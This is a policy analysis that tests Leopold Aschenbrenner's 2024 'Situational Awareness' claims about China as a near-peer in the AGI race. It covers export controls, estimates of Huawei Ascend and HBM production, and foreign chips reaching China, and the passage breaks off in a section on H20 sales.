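# Assumptions about China as the only near-peer rival in the race to AGI

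## What Situational Awareness assumed about China in 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. American companies lead the attempt to build it, and much of the argument over how fast they should go, and how closely Washington should supervise them, depends on whether anyone else could catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential answer in June 2024 in a series of essays. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argued that China could match the United States by making its own chips, building data centres and power plants faster than America, and stealing American methods. No other country appears in the series as a near-peer, meaning a rival close enough behind the leader to match it within the period that matters.

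Aschenbrenner recounts in the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* that he had spent the previous year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He says his material comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he mentions a leveraged bet he made in early 2023 on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The bet gained from the build-out he describes.

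*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits *Situational Awareness* with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, into the mainstream. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended such a project.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Aschenbrenner wrote in the second year of American export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to export the strongest AI chips there. The rule applied only to chips that met both a threshold for processing power and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which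 had nearly the same processors but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

In October 2023 the bureau closed that loophole by dropping the data-link threshold and judging chips by their processing power and their processing power per unit of area. This brought the A800 and H800 under the controls too. The 2022 rules had also restricted the machines and the help from American engineers that Chinese factories would need to make advanced chips themselves.

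Aschenbrenner praises the chip export controls as prescient but says little about what they cover. In his chapter on laboratory security, "Lock Down the Labs", he guesses that they raise the cost of computing power for Chinese developers perhaps threefold.

### Units and parts

Aschenbrenner's forecasts use the term "compute" for the computing power available to train or run AI models. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. Aschenbrenner cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, which put OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs and its GPT-4 of 2023 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He measures such growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about three.

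Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations, so he multiplies the two kinds of progress together:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer with ten times as many chips and methods that are ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. Aschenbrenner sees each factor growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. His best guess is that effective compute will rise by five orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, within a range of three to six, which is about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Together with improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work alone for weeks, he thinks this makes AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His test for AGI is whether a system could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He allows for large error bars, partly because developers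 were running out of internet text to train on and progress might stall.

That test matters because he expects an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he argues that once AI can do AI research, the equivalent of a hundred million automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expects this to produce superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than any person.

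The two things worth stealing about a model are its weights and the algorithmic secrets behind it. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, so anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. A thief who has them still has to train a model, but can use them for every later model too.

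An AI chip combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data quickly. A step called advanced packaging joins the two. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips. Each processor is made on a process node, a generation of chipmaking named in nanometres (nm), where smaller numbers mean denser transistors. The A100 uses a 7 nm process and the newer H100 a 5 nm one. According to Aschenbrenner, going beyond 7 nm requires extreme ultraviolet lithography, a printing technology whose machines Chinese chipmakers could not buy. Chinese AI chips still used Western HBM in 2024, and Aschenbrenner remarks in a footnote, with some surprise, that the export controls did not cover it.

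Analysts compare the processing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* uses this unit to project the size of the largest training clusters, the groups of linked chips on which developers train frontier models (the most capable at a given date). Aschenbrenner starts from about 10,000 H100-equivalents for GPT-4 and multiplies by ten every two years. That gives a million H100-equivalents drawing one gigawatt (GW) around 2026, ten million drawing 10 GW around 2028, and a hundred million drawing 100 GW around 2030. The last would cost more than a trillion dollars and use over a fifth of current US electricity production.

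### How a laggard becomes a rival

The China chapter of Situational Awareness, "The Free World Must Prevail", begins by conceding that China was behind. Aschenbrenner ranks Chinese language models with the second tier of American laboratories at best. Yi-Large, a Chinese model, reached the class of GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 was released. Analysts use "lag" for the time between a leading model's release and a rival's release of one that scores as well. An earlier Chinese model, Yi-34B, had essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, an American open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). China published more AI papers than the United States but, in his judgement, had produced none of the recent breakthroughs.

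Aschenbrenner thinks China's position could change quickly. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had shown that it could manufacture at 7 nm, and Huawei was using that process for its Ascend 910B AI chip. Aschenbrenner thinks 7 nm is good enough, since Nvidia's A100 uses it and most gains in AI chips have come from better design. He estimates that the Ascend's performance per dollar is two to three times worse than that of an equivalent Nvidia chip, but he thinks China could make up for this by spending more.

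Aschenbrenner is much less sure about how many chips China could make. He notes a dispute over SMIC's yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, and calls the number it could produce "a critical open question". He thinks China has "at least a very reasonable chance" of producing them at large scale within a few years, and later says he would not have high confidence that China *couldn't* get ample compute for the giant clusters. These claims are weaker than a prediction that China will succeed, and low output in 2024 or 2025 would not by itself contradict them.

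Aschenbrenner's case on chips rests on China's domestic production alone. He does mention foreign help from stolen Nvidia designs and from legal imports of ordinary chips, which would free SMIC's 7 nm lines for AI work. But no chapter names a route for smuggling Nvidia's controlled chips into China. The nearest passage concerns American companies' plans for clusters in the Middle East, where he fears that someone will steal the weights or seize the data centre. Smuggling would have strengthened his conclusion, because it gives China compute that does not depend on SMIC.

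Situational Awareness expects that if China has enough chips, the contest will depend on construction, and above all on electricity. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American capacity stayed almost flat and new projects waited years for permits. The paper calls it "quite plausible" that China will outbuild the United States on the largest clusters.

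Two passages in the data-centre chapter of Situational Awareness weaken its claim that China could outbuild America in power. Aschenbrenner supports the claim with a 100 GW cluster, which he expects around 2030. But he thinks a cluster of around $100 billion or less, a sum he associates with about 10 GW, will probably be enough for AGI. China's advantage in power would therefore matter most after AGI had arrived, although he says that power was already tight at smaller scales and that having the most compute will still matter then. He also argues that America could supply even the 100 GW from natural gas, with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants, if it relaxed its own rules, so China outbuilds America only if America leaves its permitting as it is.

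Situational Awareness expects the United States to be strongest in algorithms. It says Western laboratories should by default be "well ahead", with an advantage that may be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. That alone would give America "a reasonably comfortable lead". But the essay does not expect the lead to last, because it considers the laboratories so easy to penetrate that China can steal the methods and match American capabilities. It also rejects the objection that China could not use stolen methods without the unwritten know-how of training large models.

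The security chapter gives the reasons for this pessimism. It says that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected of the labs, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of resisting the most capable states. He concludes that failure to guard algorithmic secrets is "probably the most likely way" for China to stay competitive. This follows from his own numbers, because if the American advantage in algorithms is worth a factor of ten to a hundred, China cannot make up for it with chips that cost two to three times as much.

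China could catch up faster by stealing model weights. Aschenbrenner thought such theft mattered little in 2024, since a copy of GPT-4 without the recipe would not do much for China. He fears that China will steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion, which would let even a country far behind start its own. He writes that the weights would be all China needed, but the copies also need chips to run on. His figure of a hundred million automated researchers assumes a fleet of tens of millions of A100-class chips, and he does not work out how many researchers a Chinese fleet could run. By the same arithmetic, a fleet a hundredth the size would run about a million. That is still an enormous research staff, but it is much smaller than its American competitor's, so China's chip supply would matter even if it stole the weights.

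Situational Awareness expects China to make an extraordinary effort "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI". Aschenbrenner expects the same three developments to alert the American and Chinese governments: early automation of software engineering, soaring AI revenue and companies worth $10 trillion. He compares China with Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing hard a year and a half later. The comparison shows that a rich latecomer can catch up, though Google was already one of the world's leading centres of AI research and faced no restrictions on buying or making chips. He concedes that the Chinese government may prove incompetent, or may decide that AI threatens the party and stifle it with regulation, but he "wouldn't count on it".

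### Six claims that evidence can test

The table splits the argument into claims that can be checked against later events. The wording on leakage is from the security chapter, and the rest is from the China chapter.

| Claim | Aschenbrenner's wording | Condition or hedge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cost | Huawei's chip is "~2-3x worse on performance/$" than an Nvidia equivalent | He says it "seems" so, from rough prices | Mid-2024 |
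| Chip volume | "at least a very reasonable chance" of making 7 nm chips "at large scale" | Yield is in dispute; quantity is an open question | "in a few years" |
| Binding constraint | "won't be chips, but industrial mobilization", perhaps most of all power | Concerns the largest clusters; assumes that American permitting stays slow | About 2030 for the 100 GW cluster |
| Default algorithmic lead | Western labs "well ahead", by as much as "a 10x (or even 100x) bigger cluster" | Holds only while the labs keep their secrets | "in a few years" |
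| Leakage | "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" | Flat in some passages; elsewhere it depends on security staying poor | 12 to 24 months, so June 2025 to June 2026 |
| All-out state effort | "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort" | Once the government wakes up; incompetence or regulation could prevent it | None stated; the context suggests 2026 or 2027 |

Situational Awareness makes its claims about China with varying confidence. The claim that AGI secrets will leak to China has the most specific date and the strongest wording. The security chapter twice forecasts the leak outright, but it also says more cautiously that without better security in the next 12 to 24 months, America "may well irreversibly supply China" with the breakthroughs. If laboratories tightened their security in 2025 and the secrets did not get out, the outright forecast would be wrong, but the conditional warning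 could still have been right.

A successful theft can also stay hidden, so the absence of public reports is hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner, however, writes in the chapter *IV. The Project* of the "eventual (inevitable) discovery" of Chinese infiltration, and thinks it might help push the US government into its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

*Situational Awareness* treats a Chinese state effort partly as a planning assumption. It says America needs "to operate under the assumption" that it will face one, which can be sensible advice even if the effort is unlikely. The chapter *The Project* also says the CCP will likely have launched a formidable programme by the time the mood in Washington turns, around 2026 or 2027. This is a forecast, so evidence about Chinese budgets, laws and construction bears on it.

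Situational Awareness assumed that the United States led by default and would lose that lead if China stole its methods. If Chinese models draw level using stolen methods, Aschenbrenner was right about both the American advantage and how America would lose it. If Chinese researchers found or rebuilt the methods themselves, he was right that China is a serious rival but wrong about why. His remedy would also be wrong, because locking down American laboratories would not stop Chinese researchers from developing methods themselves.

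In its last chapter, *Situational Awareness* describes its story, including its assumptions about China, as the single most likely scenario for the decade, but says that important parts of it are "almost certainly" wrong.

### Why the length of the lead matters

The claims about China are central to the series because Aschenbrenner's argument about the safety of superintelligence depends on them. He expects the intelligence explosion to take less than a year to go from systems that current methods can mostly control to systems that they cannot. A developer might then need to stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its compute from making models stronger to making them safe. It could do so without losing its lead only if no rival were close behind.

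*Situational Awareness* argues that a two-year lead would give the United States time to slow down, deal with what goes wrong and, once it is clear that it will win, offer China and other adversaries shared benefits and non-interference in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence. With a two-month lead, it says, there would be "no margin at all for safety", and both sides would race through the intelligence explosion for fear of the other. It predicts that a treaty to slow down together would be unstable, because either side could cheat to gain a few months' advantage, which could be decisive.

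The growth rates in *Situational Awareness* allow a rough conversion of America's advantages over China into years of lead. The paper uses trends in which effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year, half from chips and half from algorithms. At that rate, a tenfold to hundredfold algorithmic advantage is worth one to two years, the same lead that the security chapter describes as a reasonable margin for getting safety right. The threefold cost attributed to export controls is worth about six months. If the algorithmic secrets leaked but the controls held, America would keep roughly that six-month lead, before counting anything China gained by building faster.

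## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make

Aschenbrenner bases his estimate that Chinese AI chips are two to three times worse value than Nvidia's on a few rough prices in a footnote. He says Huawei's Ascend 910B costs about $17,000 and performs as well as Nvidia's A100. The newer H100 was about three times as good as an A100 and sold for $20,000 to $25,000. The performance of one A100 therefore cost $6,700 to $8,300 when buying H100s and $17,000 when buying Ascends, which is 2.0 to 2.6 times as much.

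In another footnote, Aschenbrenner argues that China could bear a much larger cost penalty. Nvidia's margin is so large that making the processor accounts for less than 5% of a chip's price, or less than 20% with memory and packaging included. Chips make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre, so manufacturing them accounts for at most 10 to 12% of that cost. If China's manufacturing costs were three times as high, its data centre would cost up to a quarter more. If they were ten times as high, it would cost up to about twice as much, which Aschenbrenner thinks China "could stomach". The argument works only for manufacturing costs, because a tenfold rise in the price of the finished chip would make the data centre about six times as expensive.

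Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found no cost penalty for the 910B. They compared launch prices of about $16,000 for an Ascend, which performs 376 trillion operations a second, and $44,000 for an H100, which performs 989 trillion. Both chips come to roughly 22 billion operations a second per dollar. The disagreement is almost entirely about the price of an H100. At $22,500, the middle of Aschenbrenner's range, the H100 does about twice as much per dollar as the Ascend. His range is the better guide for 2024 because it reflects the average price buyers were then paying. Blablová and Rahman also point out that the Ascend's memory is only half as fast as the H100's, which made it less useful for large modern workloads.

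All of this concerns price. A government willing to pay any price still gets only as many chips as its factories can finish.

### From wafers to finished chips

Huawei and SMIC publish no production figures for Ascend chips, so analysts estimate output from the stages of manufacture. They begin with the number of silicon wafers that SMIC processes each month on its 7 nm lines and the share that goes to Ascends. They then calculate how many dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the processors, each wafer yields and how many of those work. Output is limited by whichever would run out first, the working dies or the available HBM stacks, and analysts also subtract the chips that fail in packaging.

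A wafer produces fewer working chips when the dies are large, because fewer fit on it and each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. By the same formula, about 18% of dies would work at 665 mm², the size Huawei used in its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. About 35% would work at 400 mm², the size in its successor, the Ascend 950. Actual yields may be better. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that put SMIC's yield at 7 nm below 50%, against 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

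*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 45,000 wafers a month would yield about 43 million dies a year. If a third of them worked, China would have about 14 million, enough for seven million 910Cs, which use two dies each. SMIC gives most of this capacity to other products, especially phone processors, but even a single-digit percentage of it could yield more than a million Ascend dies.

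Patel and colleagues therefore forecast that by the end of 2025, SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production. They also note that Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still order processors from TSMC, which frees SMIC's lines for AI chips. Aschenbrenner predicted this kind of switch in 2024, and his optimism looks justified for processors.

Memory was the harder problem. A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, and in 2024 no Chinese company made HBM in useful quantities. Making it requires thinning finished memory dies, stacking them and connecting them through thousands of tiny vertical channels. Aschenbrenner mentions a report that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, would have samples of HBM in 2025, but he does not treat memory as a possible limit on production.

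### Foreign processors and foreign memory

On 2 December 2024, six months after Situational Awareness came out, the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. The industry had expected the rule for months, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and enforcement. They put China's total stock of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks a chip.

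Huawei had also obtained foreign processors. American rules forbid TSMC to make advanced AI chips for Huawei, but TSMC made dies for the Chinese firm Sophgo, and reverse engineering showed that they matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped the shipments and notified the authorities, and it maintains that it complied with the rules. Blablová and Rahman estimate the number of dies at more than two million, and Patel and colleagues at more than 2.9 million.

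The TSMC dies make it hard to infer from Huawei's output how many AI chips China can make on its own. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. Even if one package in five failed, Huawei would have used fewer than 2.8 million dies, so on these figures TSMC could have supplied the processors for every Ascend made in those two years.

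TSMC probably did not make all the dies in Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs, since Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough for a million 910Cs in 2025 alone. But McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, says that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs may have come from SMIC. A teardown of a 910C found TSMC processors and Korean memory. Aschenbrenner had treated the 910B as evidence of what SMIC could do, but because TSMC made some of the dies, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is much weaker evidence of that than it first appears.

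### Chinese memory in late 2026

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out by the end of 2025 and Huawei's Ascend production to fall in 2026. They thought CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs with enough memory.

CXMT made real but slow progress in 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. In late October, two people familiar with the matter said that CXMT would start regular production even though as little as 20% of its HBM3E was usable, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start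 AI memory production*, puts the usable share at 20 to 30%, compared with around 70% at the Korean market leader SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT has to process about three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good chips.

CXMT is already a large maker of ordinary memory. It took 9% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in the third quarter of 2026, according to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026). But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that, as late as 25 November, no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the supplier.

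### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Ascend production nearly doubled to 1.5 million chips in 2026, mainly because Huawei designed a chip that probably needs no HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR appears to use cheaper, slower memory that CXMT makes in large amounts, and the 950DT uses HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei reduces the effect of the slower memory by aiming the 950PR at the stage in which a model reads its prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed.

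Epoch AI's estimate adds up four supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including what remained of the foreign stockpile. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and subtracts about 7.6 million for chips that Huawei had already made, including those that failed in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 survive packaging. HBM smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000, which brings the total from the stockpile to 430,000.

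Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second in the eight-bit number format FP8 and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one 950 counts as 0.51 H100e. The older 910C does not support FP8, but its 16-bit performance equals about 0.76 H100e.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
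| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All Ascends | | 1.5 million | 0.58 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and the average Nvidia chip is 6.6 times as powerful, at 3.9 H100e against 0.59 for an Ascend. Together, these differences give Nvidia about 26 times as much computing power, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the edge of Epoch AI's error margins.

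Slow progress at CXMT could widen the gap a little. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM appeared in 2026, Huawei's total would drop to about 760,000 H100e and Nvidia's lead would be 30-fold. These chips are a small part of the total in 2026, but they matter more later because the stockpile is running out. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead is nearly 200-fold in 2026 and narrows to about 100-fold by 2028, with Huawei at around a million H100e a year and Nvidia approaching a hundred million.

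A year's production of Huawei's Ascend chips built with Chinese memory would supply only a tenth of the training cluster that Aschenbrenner projects for around 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what the cluster Aschenbrenner projects for that year would need. If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, domestic chip production will limit China more than power will for the rest of the decade, contrary to what Aschenbrenner expected.

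At the essay's growth rate of tenfold a year, a 26-fold gap in compute amounts to an American lead of about 17 months, compared with the six months implied by a threefold difference in cost. The conversion is rough, because annual chip production does not determine how many chips one developer can use in one training run.

### What an Ascend costs in 2026

Aschenbrenner's cost claim has held up better. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, which has no authoritative price yet, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. In FP4, a four-bit number format, the B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion operations a second and the Ascend 2 quadrillion. Matching one B300 on paper therefore takes 6.75 Ascends and costs 3.4 times as much, slightly more than Aschenbrenner's upper figure. But the B300's memory is only twice as fast, so for work that depends on memory speed, two Ascends match one B300 at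 the same total price.

Running a trained model, or inference, requires arithmetic to read the prompt and memory speed to write the answer, since the chips repeatedly read the model's weights. A plausible range for inference is three to five Ascends per B300. Training a frontier model probably takes more than the 6.75 implied by the chips' specifications, because Huawei's software is less mature. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found a 910C to be 60% as good as an H100, although its specifications imply 76%. The same proportional shortfall for the 950DT would raise the number to between eight and nine, and a somewhat larger one to ten.

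| Basis of comparison | 950DTs needed to replace one B300 | Cost relative to one B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory speed on paper | 2 | 1.0 |
| Inference, assumed mix | 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| FP4 arithmetic on paper | 6.75 | 3.4 |
| Frontier training, allowing for weaker software | 8 to 10 | 4 to 5 |

Aschenbrenner's estimate that Chinese chips cost two to three times as much as American ones for the same performance is about right for inference but too low for frontier training. If chips make up 50 to 60% of the cost of an American data centre, paying the higher multiple of four to five for them would make the data centre about 2.5 to 3.4 times as expensive, not counting the extra power and networking. China could afford that for a few very large projects, but it could not buy large volumes of domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because no Chinese company can yet make it in volume.

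### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei published a three-year plan for its chips in September 2025 and has since extended it. It plans to double performance with each generation after the 950, releasing the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028. McGuire compared this plan with Nvidia's and found that American chips would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 to seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. He also noted that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C it replaces, and took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling. Epoch AI's compatible explanation is that many of the 910C's large dies came from TSMC, and that Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 because SMIC can make more of them without defects.

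SMIC is unlikely to close the gap by making denser chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC needs many separate passes to print the same patterns, which is slow and raises costs. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to get most of its promised gains from larger dies and more dies per package. On Huawei's schedule, its Ascend 970 will come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 was released.

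Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, each of which can exchange data with any other at full speed. In the SuperPoD, traffic between distant chips has to share narrower connections. Some models suit such a network well, especially those that divide their work among many small specialised parts. Huawei does not publish the measurements that would show how well the system runs other models. The approach also takes many scarce chips. The 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate would fill about 180 SuperPoDs if Huawei used them all that way.

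Huawei's plans for the years after 2030 rely on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor on top of another. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. Large AI dies are far harder to stack. With the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 12% of 800 mm² dies work, so only about 1% of random pairs would consist of two good ones. Manufacturers can test dies before stacking them, but they still have to bond, power and cool the result. Huawei plans its first Ascend chip with LogicFolding for 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, on a much denser process.

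### Disagreements over the numbers

Estimates of Ascend production in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source of estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | | 200,000 | |
| Blablová and Rahman, from reports | 200,000 | 400,000 (Huawei's target) | |
| McGuire, median and high cases | | 400,000 and 800,000 | 1 million and 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
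| Epoch AI | | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Patel and colleagues reject the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips because SMIC needs so little of its capacity to make a million dies. Dies are not finished chips, but the group's count of the memory stockpile also supports a higher figure. The estimates may differ partly in what they count as a Chinese chip, since one with a TSMC processor and Samsung memory is Chinese only in its design and assembly. The department also runs the export controls and has an interest in showing that they work. On balance, the higher figure is better supported because it rests on separate counts of processors and memory.

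McGuire presented 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption, though Patel and colleagues had published 805,000 as their central estimate. His conclusion still holds, because he calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

Companies in the market are more optimistic about Chinese chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, but it is the company's forecast, not a count of deliveries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "very, very close" behind. He was lobbying at the time for permission to sell more chips there, and strong competition from Huawei helped his case.

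Analysts also dispute how export controls affected Chinese industry. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared that the controls were failing, and Aschenbrenner links to that article in his passage on chips. Two years later, after Washington had also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), SemiAnalysis judged that the controls had limited Chinese production.

Others think the export controls are counterproductive. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* calls them a catalyst for China's chip industry. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion piece, predicted that SMIC's growing wafer output would yield "millions of accelerators a year". A weakness of this forecast, as of any estimate based on processors alone, is that it assumes CXMT would supply the memory in time.

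There is good evidence that China is becoming more self-sufficient. Huawei built the 950PR around memory it could probably buy at home, and Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips are helping to improve Huawei's software by using it. Chinese factories are also buying equipment that the controls mostly don't cover. At Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding stacked chips, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But the evidence so far for 2025 and 2026 is consistent with China making a larger share of its own chips while having fewer chips in total than it would have had without the controls. A real test of the catalyst argument will come if Chinese HBM reaches high volume, which Epoch AI expects towards the end of the decade.

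### What production models cannot see

The largest gap in these estimates is smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI infers the amount from the published revenues of two Samsung distributors suspected of diverting HBM to China. It treats their unusual growth as smuggling, assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. This method would miss a supplier that publishes no accounts, and Huawei has not said where its HBM comes from. Even so, smuggling would have to be enormous for Huawei to approach Nvidia's output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic HBM supply in 2028, the memory would cost over $40 billion and raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

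Small assumptions about timing can change these estimates substantially. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The reports of low yields in October and November suggest that this caution was justified.

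The forecasts could also be too low if China has secret factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and they describe a network of plants hidden behind shell companies. Extra processors would help little while China is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they would matter once CXMT or another Chinese company can make it well.

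Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, so adding Cambricon, Alibaba and others would bring the national total for 2026 to roughly 1.1 million H100e. Nvidia is likewise only part of the supply outside China, since it uses only about half of the world's HBM and companies such as Google and AMD also design AI chips. None of these production figures include the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, rent abroad or buy from smugglers.

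## Trade records and court cases on foreign chips reaching China

About two-thirds of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies in spring 2026 came from foreign chips that they had bought legally, bought from smugglers or rented abroad, according to analyst Aqib Zakaria's count in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Aschenbrenner's chapter on China discusses none of these routes, which supplied most of China's compute two years later.

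### Weakened chips that Nvidia sold legally

Nvidia redesigned its chips for China each time the US tightened its export rules, replacing the A800 and H800 with the H20 after October 2023. The H20 has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, an upgraded H100 with more memory, but it has very fast memory. Zakaria estimates China's legal purchases at about 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. He is more confident in this number than in any other part of his count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

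| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | To October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | To October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The H100e unit measures arithmetic but not memory, so it understates the H20's value. Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's legal purchases would equal about 1.7 million H100s. The lower H100e figure better indicates how much training China could do with these chips.

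### Decisions on the H20 and H200 since April 2025

In April 2025 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped its sale there. China had by then imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington lifted the restriction about three months later, in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, so sales did not resume.

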